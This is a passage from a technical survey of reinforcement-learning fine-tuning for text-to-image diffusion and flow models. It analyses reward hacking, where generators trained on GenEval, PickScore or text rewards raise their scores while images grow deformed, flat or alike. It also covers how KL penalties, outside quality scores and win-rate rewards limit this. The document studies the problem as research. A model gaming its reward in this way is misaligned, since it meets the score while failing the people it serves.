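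The score Hong and colleagues built to penalise defects did not meaningfully improve during training with any of the existing rewards. This shows that the rewards don't remove defects, but it doesn't establish that training adds them, since Janus-Pro may well have drawn bad tennis rackets from the beginning.

Evidence from a flow model comes closer to showing that training adds deformities. *GRPO-Guard* includes portraits from a Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium model trained with Flow-GRPO on PickScore, a predictor of human preference. The body proportions became distorted as training went on. However, PickScore is not an alignment reward, and for GenEval training the published evidence of deformity consists mostly of example images.

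### Fewer different pictures

Training can also make the images for a prompt look alike. In the same PickScore run, faces were nearly identical across seeds, as in Liu and colleagues' run on a preference reward without the KL penalty.

Hu and colleagues put numbers on the loss for DDPO, using Stable Diffusion 1.4, 20 denoising steps and 25,600 scored images. They measured variety with the inception score,

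$$\text{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big),$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is a classifier's distribution over labels for one image and $p(y)$ is the average of these distributions over all the images. If the classifier gives every image the same distribution, the score is 1, the lowest possible value. The table puts the scores beside CLIPScore on prompts that were not in the training set.

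| Kind of prompt | Inception score before | Inception score after DDPO | CLIPScore before, new prompts | CLIPScore after DDPO, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An animal and an activity | 1.318 | 1.289 | 0.3515 | 0.3698 |
| A coloured fruit or vegetable | 1.413 | 1.332 | 0.3168 | 0.3175 |
| Two objects in a spatial relation | 1.358 | 1.327 | 0.2977 | 0.3134 |

Variety fell by about 9%, 20% and 9%, measured from the score's minimum of 1. The fruit and vegetable prompts lost the most variety and had the smallest gain in alignment on new prompts, which was close to zero. Hu and colleagues note that the backgrounds on these prompts and the spatial ones tended to become a single colour. A plain background doesn't lower the alignment score for a prompt like "purple carrot", which doesn't mention a setting.

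These figures probably understate the problem. Each score covers the images for a whole set of prompts, so a cat and a dog count as variety even if every cat looks the same. Someone who wants four options for one prompt cares about the differences between seeds, which this measure mixes with the differences between prompts. Hu and colleagues replaced the usual classifier with CLIP's image encoder, but CLIP also supplied the reward. Training towards images that CLIP scores highly could therefore shift the variety measure for reasons unrelated to variety.

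### Scores that played no part in training

The simplest way to notice these failures is to track a second score that training never optimises. Black and colleagues did this in an early comparison with another method. They trained one model on four prompts with ImageReward, a predictor of human preference, and tracked an aesthetic predictor released with the LAION image collection. On "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score dropped within 25,000 scored images. The drop was not severe, and it appeared only on this prompt, the only one of the four that specified a number.

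A poorly chosen check can miss the damage. In the aesthetic predictor's training data, the images people rated highest were mostly artwork, and when Black and colleagues used the predictor as a reward, DDPO turned naturalistic images into drawings. If the predictor had been used to check the dolphins on bikes, it might have given them higher scores as they became more cartoonish.

Scores for other skills can also show damage that the trained score misses. When Flow-GRPO trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write text, the model's text score rose from 0.58 to 0.94, but it got worse at drawing the right objects, and its GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.52.

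### The gold score

*GRPO-Guard* averages three outside scores, HPSv2 (a version of HPS), ImageReward and UnifiedReward, into what it calls the gold score. Each score is first divided by the reference model's value, so the reference model gets exactly 1. The images come from prompts that accompany PickScore and are unrelated to GenEval's templates. The table gives the results for plain Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without the KL penalty.

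| Training reward | Reward before and after | HPSv2 | ImageReward | UnifiedReward | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | – | 0.293 | 1.06 | 3.31 | 1.00 |
| GenEval | 0.63 to 0.94 | 0.236 | 0.85 | 3.05 | 0.84 |
| Text in images | 0.58 to 0.94 | 0.274 | 0.82 | 3.07 | 0.88 |
| PickScore | 21.5 to 23.1 | 0.329 | 1.40 | 3.46 | 1.16 |

The GenEval run lasted 1,860 steps and reached about the same reward as Liu and colleagues' published model, but all three component scores fell. Training FLUX.1-dev with DanceGRPO had a similar but milder effect. GenEval rose from 0.63 to 0.80, the gold score fell to 0.88, and the images developed horizontal and vertical stripes.

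*GRPO-Guard* also plots a gold score alongside the reward during training. For plain Flow-GRPO on GenEval, the reward climbs quickly while the gold score declines continuously, starting well before the reward levels off. For the GenEval and text runs, the plotted gold score is PickScore alone rather than the three-part average, because computing three scores throughout training would take a lot of compute. PickScore ended the GenEval run at 20.4, down from 21.5. On the text reward, the images deteriorated rapidly from around the middle of training.

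The size of the fall is hard to interpret because dividing by the reference model's value makes sense only if each scale has a meaningful zero. UnifiedReward runs from 1 to 5, so the drop from 3.31 to 3.05 is 8% measured from zero and 11% measured from the bottom of the scale. The direction of the change is much more certain than the figure of 0.84, because all three scores fell.

### Correcting the reward for lost quality

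Wang and colleagues fold the quality check into the reward's own score. UnifiedReward gives separate marks from 1 to 5 for alignment, coherence (whether the picture hangs together) and style. Their corrected score is

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r\,(\hat{u} - 3) + 0.2,$$

where $r$ is the ordinary score and $\hat{u}$ is the average of the UnifiedReward marks. They subtract 3 because the average mostly falls between 3 and 4, and the 0.2 is there only to make the charts easier to draw. If quality drops while $r$ rises, the product can fall. The table shows it for Flow-GRPO on FLUX.1-dev.

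| Task | Ordinary score | Alignment | Coherence | Style | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, untrained | 0.62 | 3.30 | 3.62 | 3.24 | 0.465 |
| GenEval, step 680 | 0.85 | 3.44 | 3.53 | 3.11 | 0.476 |
| GenEval, step 920 | 0.89 | 3.45 | 3.51 | 3.09 | 0.464 |
| Text, untrained | 0.58 | 3.26 | 3.76 | 3.26 | 0.449 |
| Text, step 160 | 0.87 | 3.29 | 3.73 | 3.18 | 0.548 |
| Text, step 400 | 0.95 | 3.12 | 3.71 | 3.05 | 0.481 |

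An alignment score can detect lost detail only when the prompt describes that detail. On GenEval, the score rises throughout training even as the pictures turn into flat drawings. Wang and colleagues explain that GenEval prompts name only objects and their attributes, so a picture with no detail still includes everything the prompt mentions. They therefore leave the alignment score out of the corrected score for GenEval. The text-rendering prompts describe whole scenes, such as a jewellery shop window with a sale sign among the diamonds. On these prompts, the alignment score rises at first because the words are right, then drops as the lettering crowds out the scene.

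The GenEval run's corrected score at step 920 is no better than the untrained model's. That result depends heavily on the formula's use of 3 as the number to subtract. Coherence and style fell by only about 0.13 of a point on average, but subtracting 3 makes the quality factor fall from 0.43 to 0.30, which is enough to cancel the whole gain in GenEval. If the formula subtracted 1, the bottom of the scale, the factor would barely change, and the corrected score would rise by about 32% and still be rising at step 920. The formula is useful for comparing two methods at the same reward, where the choice of constant matters less, but it can't be used to judge whether a training run was worthwhile. Wang and colleagues say that it follows the trend of reward hacking but doesn't measure its degree.

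### Asking people

Human raters avoid some of these problems. Wang and colleagues had 21 people each judge 20 sets of four images made for text prompts. Each set had one image from the untrained FLUX.1-dev, one from each of the two Flow-GRPO checkpoints and one from the researchers' own method. People chose the best image on three criteria and could also declare a tie among the trained models.

| Choice | Text accuracy | Match to the prompt | Image quality |
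|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained FLUX.1-dev | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| Flow-GRPO at 0.87 | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO at 0.95 | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| Wang and colleagues' method at 0.87 | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Tie among the trained models | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

Most votes on text accuracy were ties, although the automatic scores were 0.87 and 0.95. The higher score therefore brought almost no visible improvement in the text, and it came with a large loss in everything else. People also judged the untrained model better than either Flow-GRPO checkpoint at matching the prompt, even though it got the text wrong far more often, presumably because they cared more about the rest of the scene.

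The study is small and covers only the text task. *GRPO-Guard* reports a human comparison for both GenEval and text, with 100 pairs of images, in which people clearly preferred the quality of images from its repaired training to those from the plain version. But both images in each pair came from trained models, so the result can't show how far either model had fallen below the reference model. Neither study had people directly compare a model damaged by GenEval training, the kind most often used as an example of reward hacking, with its starting point.

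### When the check resembles the reward

An outside score is useful only to the extent that it is independent of the training reward, as the PickScore run shows most clearly. Its gold score rose to 1.16, which would normally count as a success, while the portraits converged on one face and the bodies lost their proportions. PickScore and HPSv2 both come from fine-tuning CLIP on records of which images people prefer, so a model trained to raise its PickScore will tend to score higher on HPSv2 too, whether or not the pictures are good. ImageReward starts from a different network but learns from the same kind of data. All three parts of the gold score also grade one image at a time, so repeating the same face across images can't lower it.

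For a VQA reward, the equivalent problem is a judge from the same family as the model that guided training. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* used a critic from the Qwen3-VL family to point out mistakes in the images, trained the generator on corrected descriptions, and used a smaller Qwen3-VL model for the official GenEval 2 scoring. This is not policy-gradient training, but the checking problem is the same. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the main method gained 11.1 points with the Qwen judge and 12.5 with InternVL3.5, which is from a different family. On Qwen-Image, the gains were 11.4 and 8.8. The InternVL3.5 scores showed no sign that the gains came from errors peculiar to Qwen.

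Agreement between judges did not protect against unrequested content. In a deliberate test, the critic was told to add warm sunset light to every description it rewrote. After training, one of the comparison methods put a sunset in more than 80% of its images on every generator, up from under 3% before. Its GenEval 2 score on Qwen-Image still rose from 31.8 to 37.6. Only a separate question about sunsets revealed them. That kind of check works well for faults someone has already thought of.

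Even an independent quality scorer is itself a model, and it may not detect a deformed object at all. On Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs of images, HPS and DeQA were close to chance, and two other scorers did worse. The LAION aesthetic predictor gave the higher score to the defective image in 118 pairs, and MANIQA, a general image-quality model, did so in 122. If training pushed a generator towards defects like these, both scores could go up.

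## What does the KL penalty hold back, and what does it cost?

The most damaged images in Liu and colleagues' experiments came from a run without a KL penalty, the term in the training objective that discourages the model from moving away from the reference model. With the penalty, the model reached the same GenEval score and kept most of its image quality. But training took longer, the model kept some of the reference model's mistakes, and the images for each prompt still became more alike.

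### Why tie the model to its starting point?

*DPOK* (2023), one of the first policy-gradient methods for text-to-image diffusion models, gives the basic argument for the penalty. Reward models learned from human or AI feedback have flaws. A generator trained only on their scores may exploit those flaws and lose more of its original ability than the task requires. Penalizing divergence from the pretrained model limits that loss.

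Users only see the finished image, so the cost should ideally compare finished images, but their exact likelihoods are out of reach. *DPOK* gets around this with an inequality:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0 \mid c)\big) \;\le\; \sum_t \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\big)\Big].$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The left side compares the two models' distributions of finished images. The right side adds up the differences at each denoising step, which a program can calculate. If that sum is small, the two models produce nearly the same distribution of images.

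The penalty can be large even when two models produce the same images, because it also counts differences in the sampling paths that lead to them. The guarantee is also looser for flow models, because it covers the noisy sampler used in training, while the finished model runs without added noise.

### The cost of one step

The KL divergence is the average, over draws from the first distribution, of the logarithm of how much more likely the first distribution makes the draw than the second. Suppose the trained model and the reference model have bell curves of the same width $\sigma$ at some step, with centres $\mu$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$. A draw from the trained model is $x = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard random noise. Then

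$$\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} = \frac{\lVert x-\mu_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2 - \lVert x-\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{2\sigma\,\varepsilon\cdot(\mu-\mu_{\text{ref}}) + \lVert \mu-\mu_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The noise averages to zero, which removes the first term on the right:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{\lVert \mu-\mu_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

For one pixel with a standard deviation of 0.10, moving the mean from 0.50 to 0.51 gives a KL divergence of $0.01^2/0.02 = 0.005$. Moving it twice as far makes the divergence four times as large.

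In Flow-GRPO's sampler, the width of a step is $\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$, and the centre depends on the predicted velocity $v$. Both models start the step from the same noisy image, so their centres differ only through their velocities. The velocity enters the centre twice, once directly and once through the correction for the added noise, which gives

$$\mu-\mu_{\text{ref}} = -\Delta t\left(1+\frac{\sigma_t^2(1-t)}{2t}\right)(v-v_{\text{ref}}) = -\Delta t\left(1+\frac{a^2}{2}\right)(v-v_{\text{ref}}).$$

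The second equality uses $\sigma_t^2 = a^2\,t/(1-t)$. Squaring this and dividing by twice the variance, $2\sigma_t^2\Delta t$, gives the penalty for one step:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{\Delta t}{2}\left(\frac{a}{2}+\frac{1}{a}\right)^2\frac{1-t}{t}\,\lVert v-v_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2.$$

The table gives the coefficient of the squared velocity difference for ten steps ($\Delta t = 0.1$) and $a = 0.7$, the noise level that Liu and colleagues use.

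| Time $t$ (1 is pure noise) | Standard deviation of the added noise | Weight on the squared velocity change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.018 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.068 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 1.42 |

The KL penalty for the same change in velocity is 81 times as large at $t = 0.1$ as at $t = 0.9$. The change moves the centre equally far at both times, but the added noise is nine times narrower at $t = 0.1$, so the shift is much larger relative to the noise.

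Because early steps settle the layout and late ones the fine detail, the formula suggests that the penalty is small for rearranging objects and large for changing how surfaces look. This is an inference from the mathematics, and Liu and colleagues report no experiment that tests it. The penalty also compares the trained and reference models on the same noisy image, so once an early step has placed a dog on the right, the reference model would probably also finish the picture with the dog there, and the new layout adds little further penalty.

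Choi and colleagues use the same factor, $(1-t)/t$, to weight the prediction errors from which they estimate how likely the model is to produce an image. They call this path-KL weighting. Of the six versions of the estimate they tried, only the four without path-KL weighting trained stably and scored well. The experiment doesn't test the penalty, but it suggests that weighting the last steps so heavily isn't always a good choice.

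### What the penalty would do if training were perfect

If training could find the best possible trade-off between the reward $R$ and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ on the finished images, the result would be

$$\pi_*(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x)/\beta\big),$$

as Choi and colleagues note. The ideal model takes the reference model's images and multiplies the probability of each by a factor that depends only on its reward. Suppose the reference model draws three kinds of picture for "four giraffes", and $\beta$ is 0.04.

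| Picture | Reward | Share before training | Share in the ideal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four clean giraffes | 1 | 30% | 75% |
| Four giraffes, two sharing a leg | 1 | 10% | 25% |
| Three clean giraffes | 0.75 | 60% | 0.3% |

Raising an image's reward by 0.25 makes it $e^{6.25}$, or about 520, times more likely relative to images whose reward is unchanged. Images with equal rewards keep their original proportions, here three clean ones for each one with a shared leg. So the ideal model would not drift towards waxy coats or blank backgrounds unless these raised the score.

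But the fraction of pictures in which giraffes share a leg still rises from 10% to 25%, because the reference model's pictures of four giraffes had that fault more often than its pictures of three. A penalty strong enough to prevent this would also prevent the gain in counting. The penalty limits new damage but doesn't remove faults already present in the reference model's high-scoring images.

### Runs with and without the penalty

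Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two rewards, GenEval and one for writing requested text, each with and without the KL penalty. They measured image quality on DrawBench, a separate benchmark with a wide range of prompts. In the table, the task score is the score the model trained on, and higher is better in every column.

| Training run | Task score | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
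|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.63 (GenEval), 0.59 (text) | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval, penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Text, penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 |

Without the penalty, all four quality and preference scores fell on both tasks. DeQA fell by 1.30 in the GenEval run and 0.41 in the text run. With the penalty, DeQA barely changed, and ImageReward and UnifiedReward rose above the reference model's scores. Part of that rise probably reflects better prompt alignment, since ImageReward also measures how well an image matches its prompt. Without the penalty, the PickScore run lost variety instead of quality.

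Choi and colleagues later measured the released GenEval model, which was trained with the KL penalty, and got similar results. Its aesthetic score was 5.32, against 5.36 for the reference model, and its ImageReward was 1.06, against 0.85.

This is good evidence that the penalty preserves the surface quality of the images. It is weaker evidence about whether the objects are well formed, because DeQA and the preference scores often fail to separate clean objects from deformed ones. No study has asked people to compare the two GenEval models.

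The penalty also slows training, especially at the start, and Liu and colleagues say that the penalised run needs longer to reach the same reward. GRPO-Guard's run without a penalty reached 0.94 on GenEval in 1,860 steps, while Liu and colleagues' published model took a reported 5,600. This threefold difference is only a rough guide to the slowdown, because the runs come from different papers and their settings may differ in other ways. The penalty also requires a second velocity prediction at each step, from the reference model.

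The KL penalty doesn't prevent all reward hacking. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that hacking still occurs for certain prompts, but they don't say which. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models* reports that the released GenEval model generates nearly the same composition for every seed on position prompts.

### Readings that stay frozen

In the same study, Zhang and Liu compare the released GenEval models trained with and without the KL penalty on all 553 prompts, using 32 images per prompt. The table shows the share of images that pass the strict rule.

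| Skill | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Two objects | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Counting | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Colours | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Position | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Colours on two objects | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| All prompts | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The two models perform almost the same on each skill but differ on individual prompts. Their success rates differ by more than 0.1 on 117 prompts, and the model trained without the penalty does better on 62 of these and worse on 55. The table below shows some of the largest differences, as the number of correct images out of 32.

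| Prompt | Reference model | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A purple bear | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| A brown orange | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| An orange handbag and a green carrot | 0 | 2 | 25 |
| A tie right of a baseball bat | 0 | 30 | 3 |
| A cow and a horse | 9 | 30 | 3 |
| A white sandwich | 9 | 27 | 1 |
| A red umbrella and a blue couch | 24 | 31 | 9 |

For the prompt "a purple bear", the model trained with the KL penalty still draws a toy, which the detector labels "teddy bear". Without the penalty, the model draws the animal and passes the detector's check every time, but always in the same pale style.

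Zhang and Liu attribute the difference to how many prompts a change affects. To draw an animal, the model has to change how it interprets the word "bear", which raises the KL penalty on every prompt that contains the word. Unlike with the position prompts, successes on other prompts don't help the model learn to draw the bear.

With $\beta$ at 0.04, the ideal solution would multiply the probability of an image that scores 1, relative to one that scores 0, by about 70 billion. It would therefore draw the animal instead of the toy unless the reference model almost never draws the animal. The toy more likely persists because of the training process. The reference model produced no accepted purple bear in 128 tries, so training rarely has a success to reinforce, and the penalty keeps pulling back any small shift that other prompts cause.

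Whether this is a drawback depends on the prompt. Many people would accept a purple toy bear, so on this prompt the penalty mostly kept the model from adapting to the detector's category names. The loss is clearer when the prompt asks for a brown orange. With the penalty, the model still draws an orange-coloured one, while without it the model draws a dried slice, which is a reasonable answer.

Ten prompts also ended more than 0.1 below the reference model's success rate without the penalty, compared with only one with it ("a person and a snowboard", which fell from 25 correct images to 21). Nine of those ten improved on the reference model when the penalty was used. But two runs with identical settings would also differ on some prompts, and Zhang and Liu had only one model of each kind. Some of the 117 differences are therefore probably due to chance, though a change from 0 to 32 is unlikely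 to be.

### Variety still falls

Liu and colleagues say, based on their PickScore run, that the penalty maintains diversity. The GenEval model keeps less of it. Zhang and Liu measured diversity over 200 prompts as the average distance between eight images for the same prompt, using DINOv2, a network that turns images into numerical descriptions of their content. The average fell from 0.36 for the reference model to 0.24 for the model trained with the penalty.

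Failed images tend to be varied, so removing them could lower the distance without any harm. Zhang and Liu therefore repeated the measurement using only correct images, on the 127 prompts where both models had at least three.

| Skill | All images, before | All images, after | Correct images only, before | Correct images only, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
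| Two objects | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Counting | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Colours | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Position | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Colours on two objects | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| All | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

Correct images became more alike on every skill, although in the last two columns the position, counting and colour rows are each based on fewer than ten prompts. Training fell well short of the ideal solution, which would keep all perfect-scoring images in their old proportions, so correct images should have stayed as varied as before. Instead, the average distance between them fell by almost a third.

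This loss of diversity fits the inference that the KL penalty is small for changes to the early steps, which decide the composition. A model can therefore settle on one layout for a prompt with little penalty, while its textures stay close to the reference model's. A simpler explanation is that any training that copies the successful images in a group makes images more alike, and a penalty only slows this down.

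Images seem to lose more variety without the penalty. Zhang and Liu describe images that all share one pale background and have nearly identical compositions, but they report no distance for the model trained without the penalty, so how much variety the penalty preserves is unknown.

### Does the penalty only stop training early?

Stopping a run before the images deteriorate is simpler than adding a penalty. If the two do the same job, the penalty is unnecessary.

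*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found evidence that the KL penalty acts like early stopping in language models. The experiments trained a model on a proxy reward and tracked a separate "gold" reward that stood in for the true goal. A stronger penalty made the gold score settle earlier but did not change the score at any given distance from the starting model, measured by KL divergence. The paper warns that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

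Black and colleagues gave this possible equivalence as their reason for choosing DDPO's final checkpoints by eye, but they did not test it for image models.

Black and colleagues compared DDPO with *DPOK*, which uses the penalty. Both methods trained on ImageReward with the same four prompts, and DDPO scored higher on every prompt after 20,000 scored images. The comparison shows little about the penalty's effect because Black and colleagues took the *DPOK* scores from its paper, used their own training settings, and trained one model on all four prompts instead of one per prompt. Raising the training score should also be easier without a penalty. DDPO did better on the aesthetic predictor too, but in the same run its aesthetic score for "four wolves in the park" dropped within 25,000 scored images. A penalty is meant to prevent such drops, but no one tested whether adding one to DDPO would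 do so.

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test on images and concluded that the penalty is not equivalent to early stopping. Their GenEval runs with and without the penalty reached the same reward but had very different DeQA scores. Early stopping could match the penalty only if the run without it had passed through a point with a high reward and intact images. GRPO-Guard's curves for a similar run make that unlikely, because the outside quality score was already falling well before the reward levelled off. Stopping earlier would have preserved some quality but given up part of the gain in alignment.

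The reason may be that a GenEval reward doesn't depend on most of the picture. Suppose training changes both the number of giraffes, which affects the reward, and the texture of their coats, which doesn't. Early stopping can only limit both changes together. The penalty can pull the texture back towards the reference model while the count keeps improving. If the new texture makes the giraffes easier to detect, though, pulling it back also lowers the reward.

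The results for language models and image models may not conflict. In the language-model experiments, the gold score depended on distance from the original model, and the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold by raising the proxy score at a given distance. This doesn't help when the proxy is an imperfect copy of the gold reward. But a GenEval score mostly reflects real skill, and it doesn't measure image quality. If image quality depends on distance, a method that reaches a high GenEval score at a short distance is useful.

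*Flow-DPPO* allows a rough check because it reports the final scores of several training variants and how far each had moved from the reference model by the end of training. All of them trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the GenEval 2 reward alone, but they used different samplers and different ways of limiting each update. The last column shows HPSv2, a predictor of human preference, on prompts unrelated to the reward.

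| Training variant | KL divergence from the reference (thousandths) | GenEval 2 | HPSv2 on unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 12.4 | 0.210 |
| Flow-DPPO | 1.16 | 78.9 | 0.253 |
| Flow-DPPO with CPS | 1.60 | 84.1 | 0.246 |
| GRPO-Guard | 2.05 | 85.8 | 0.214 |
| Flow-GRPO | 2.34 | 56.6 | 0.206 |
| Flow-CPS | 2.41 | 74.8 | 0.220 |

Coefficients-preserving sampling (CPS) adds less noise than Flow-GRPO's sampler. Among the trained models, HPSv2 mostly falls as the distance grows. The GenEval 2 score shows no such pattern, and the Flow-GRPO model moved twice as far as the Flow-DPPO model but scored much lower on it. Distance therefore seems to be a rough guide to quality but a poor guide to how much alignment a method gained. The comparison covers only five models and one quality measure, and distances under different samplers are not strictly comparable.

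A decisive experiment would compare image quality at equal reward and at equal distance, using many checkpoints from runs with and without the penalty. For now, the evidence favours Liu and colleagues on detector rewards. It is much less clear for rewards that already measure general appeal, which overlap with the quality scores.

### Choosing the strength

Liu and colleagues adjusted $\beta$ until the divergence from the reference model stayed small and nearly constant during training. They settled on 0.04 for GenEval and text and 0.01 for PickScore, and kept all other settings the same across the three tasks. The divergence is the useful measure of whether the penalty is strong enough, because the reward curve can't show this. Both GenEval runs ended at 0.95.

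The same $\beta$ can give different penalty strengths in different methods. Flow-GRPO applies it next to advantages, which are scores divided by a standard deviation $s$. Maximising $r/s - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$ is the same as maximising $r - \beta s D_{\text{KL}}$, so the effective strength relative to the raw reward is $\beta s$. With $\beta = 0.04$ and $s = 0.25$, this is 0.01. If the code divides by each group's own standard deviation, the penalty becomes weaker relative to the raw reward as the scores within a group converge. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch reduces this effect for any single prompt.

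The KL penalty also depends on the sampler's noise level $a$. In the formula for one step, the factor $(a/2 + 1/a)^2$ is 3.16 at $a = 0.7$ and 5.06 at $a = 0.5$, so the same change in velocity incurs a penalty about 60% larger at the lower noise level. Changing the sampler therefore requires tuning $\beta$ again.

*Flow-DPPO* includes one of the few published tests of different penalty strengths. It trained the nine-billion-parameter FLUX.2-klein model on four rewards at once (GenEval 2, CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2) with the CPS sampler, and compared three values of $\beta$. The best value was 0.001, which reduced early reward hacking on PickScore and HPSv2. Training with it gave a higher final GenEval 2 score than training without the penalty, and did not lower any of the other final rewards.

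In this case the penalty raised the main reward instead of slowing it down. The paper's explanation is that the preference scores are easy to exploit early on, and holding them back keeps the four rewards' influence on the updates in balance. That benefit may not appear when there is only one reward. The value of 0.001 also can't be compared directly with Flow-GRPO's 0.04, because the experiments in *Flow-DPPO* add noise at only three steps per image, all in the first half of the path. Steps without added noise have no bell curve to compare, so the penalty never applies to the late steps, where Flow-GRPO's penalty is strongest.

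## Why do the built-in limits on each update fail to stop it?

Flow-GRPO limits each update in two ways besides the KL penalty. It divides a group's scores by a standard deviation to keep the advantages at a standard size, and it clips the importance ratio so that one batch of images can't change the model too much. Reward hacking still occurs. Three research teams partly attribute it to these limits, and each has proposed a fix.

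### Small differences, full-size advantages

Suppose four images for one prompt score 0.901, 0.900, 0.900 and 0.899. The mean is 0.900 and the standard deviation is about 0.0007, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The pictures of cups and plates that scored 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5 had the same advantages, but the best of those got everything right and the worst had two mistakes. The update pushes just as hard for a gap of 0.002, which may reflect only a slightly darker background.

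The gradient contains a factor of $1/s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of a group's scores, so it magnifies small gaps most when the images score nearly the same. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the result an illusory advantage. The same factor magnifies the scorer's biases. If a scorer gives dark images an extra 0.001, the bonus hardly matters in a group with real differences, but in a group of nearly equal images it determines which ones training reinforces.

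This kind of drift appeared when FLUX.1-dev was trained with Flow-GRPO on learned scorers. With HPSv2 as the reward, image quality began to collapse around step 160, with severe over-saturation, while the score kept rising. With UnifiedReward, the images gradually became unnaturally dark. HPSv2's scores within a group were closer together than UnifiedReward's, which fits the explanation, but this is weak evidence because the two scorers differ in many other ways.

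Detector rewards rarely produce a gap of 0.001, because the graded GenEval reward takes only a few values on most prompts. Normalisation can still distort them late in training. Suppose a prompt asks for four giraffes, and 23 of 24 images get full marks while the detector finds only three giraffes in the last one. That image gets an advantage of −4.80 and the others get +0.21 each. If the detector missed a giraffe, the update pushes the model away from a good image nearly five times as hard as it would push it away from a failed image in a group where half the images fail.

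Flow-GRPO's released code largely avoids this fault because it divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. But *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) still describes normalisation within each prompt's group as common practice. Savani and colleagues, who credit each denoising step with its own change in score, avoided a similar problem by normalising across all steps together. Normalising each step separately would inflate the noise in late steps, where the changes are small.

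### Win rates in place of scores

Pref-GRPO replaces each image's score with its win rate against the rest of the group:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}\left(x^i \succ x^j\right),$$

where $G$ is the number of images in the group and the indicator is 1 when a vision-language model prefers image $i$ to image $j$. The method then turns the win rates into advantages in the usual way, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

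That last step weakens part of the argument. A clear ranking of four images gives win rates of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and so advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, however little the images differ. Scores of 0.901, 0.9002, 0.8998 and 0.899 would have given similar advantages of +1.39, +0.28, −0.28 and −1.39. Win rates therefore don't make the update any smaller for near-equal images, and they help only if a direct comparison picks the better image more reliably than a tiny gap in scores does. Wang, Li and colleagues also argue that it does, because choosing between two similar pictures is easier than giving each a well-calibrated score.

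They trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, generating eight images per prompt from a shared seed and using UnifiedReward-Think to compare the images in pairs. They tested the trained model on GenEval, T2I-CompBench and their own UniGenBench, which has 600 prompts and uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader. They did not use ImageReward or the aesthetic score in training.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
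|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 48.17 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 score | 58.77 | 59.31 | 46.77 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward score | 63.62 | 67.28 | 50.20 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward score, turned into win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | – | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pairwise judge (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 | 70.53 | 51.85 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

The fourth row keeps the UnifiedReward scores but uses them only to rank the images. In the examples shown, this removed most of the dark drift, and Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that relative comparison is the key stabilising factor. On the benchmarks, however, most of the gain came with the new judge. Ranking accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points that Pref-GRPO gained over UnifiedReward on UniGenBench, and 0.9 of the 3.3 points on GenEval.

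The scores in the last two columns don't show whether Pref-GRPO avoids reward hacking, because the HPSv2 run beat the untrained model on both even though its images were badly over-saturated. The claim that Pref-GRPO avoids it relies on example images.

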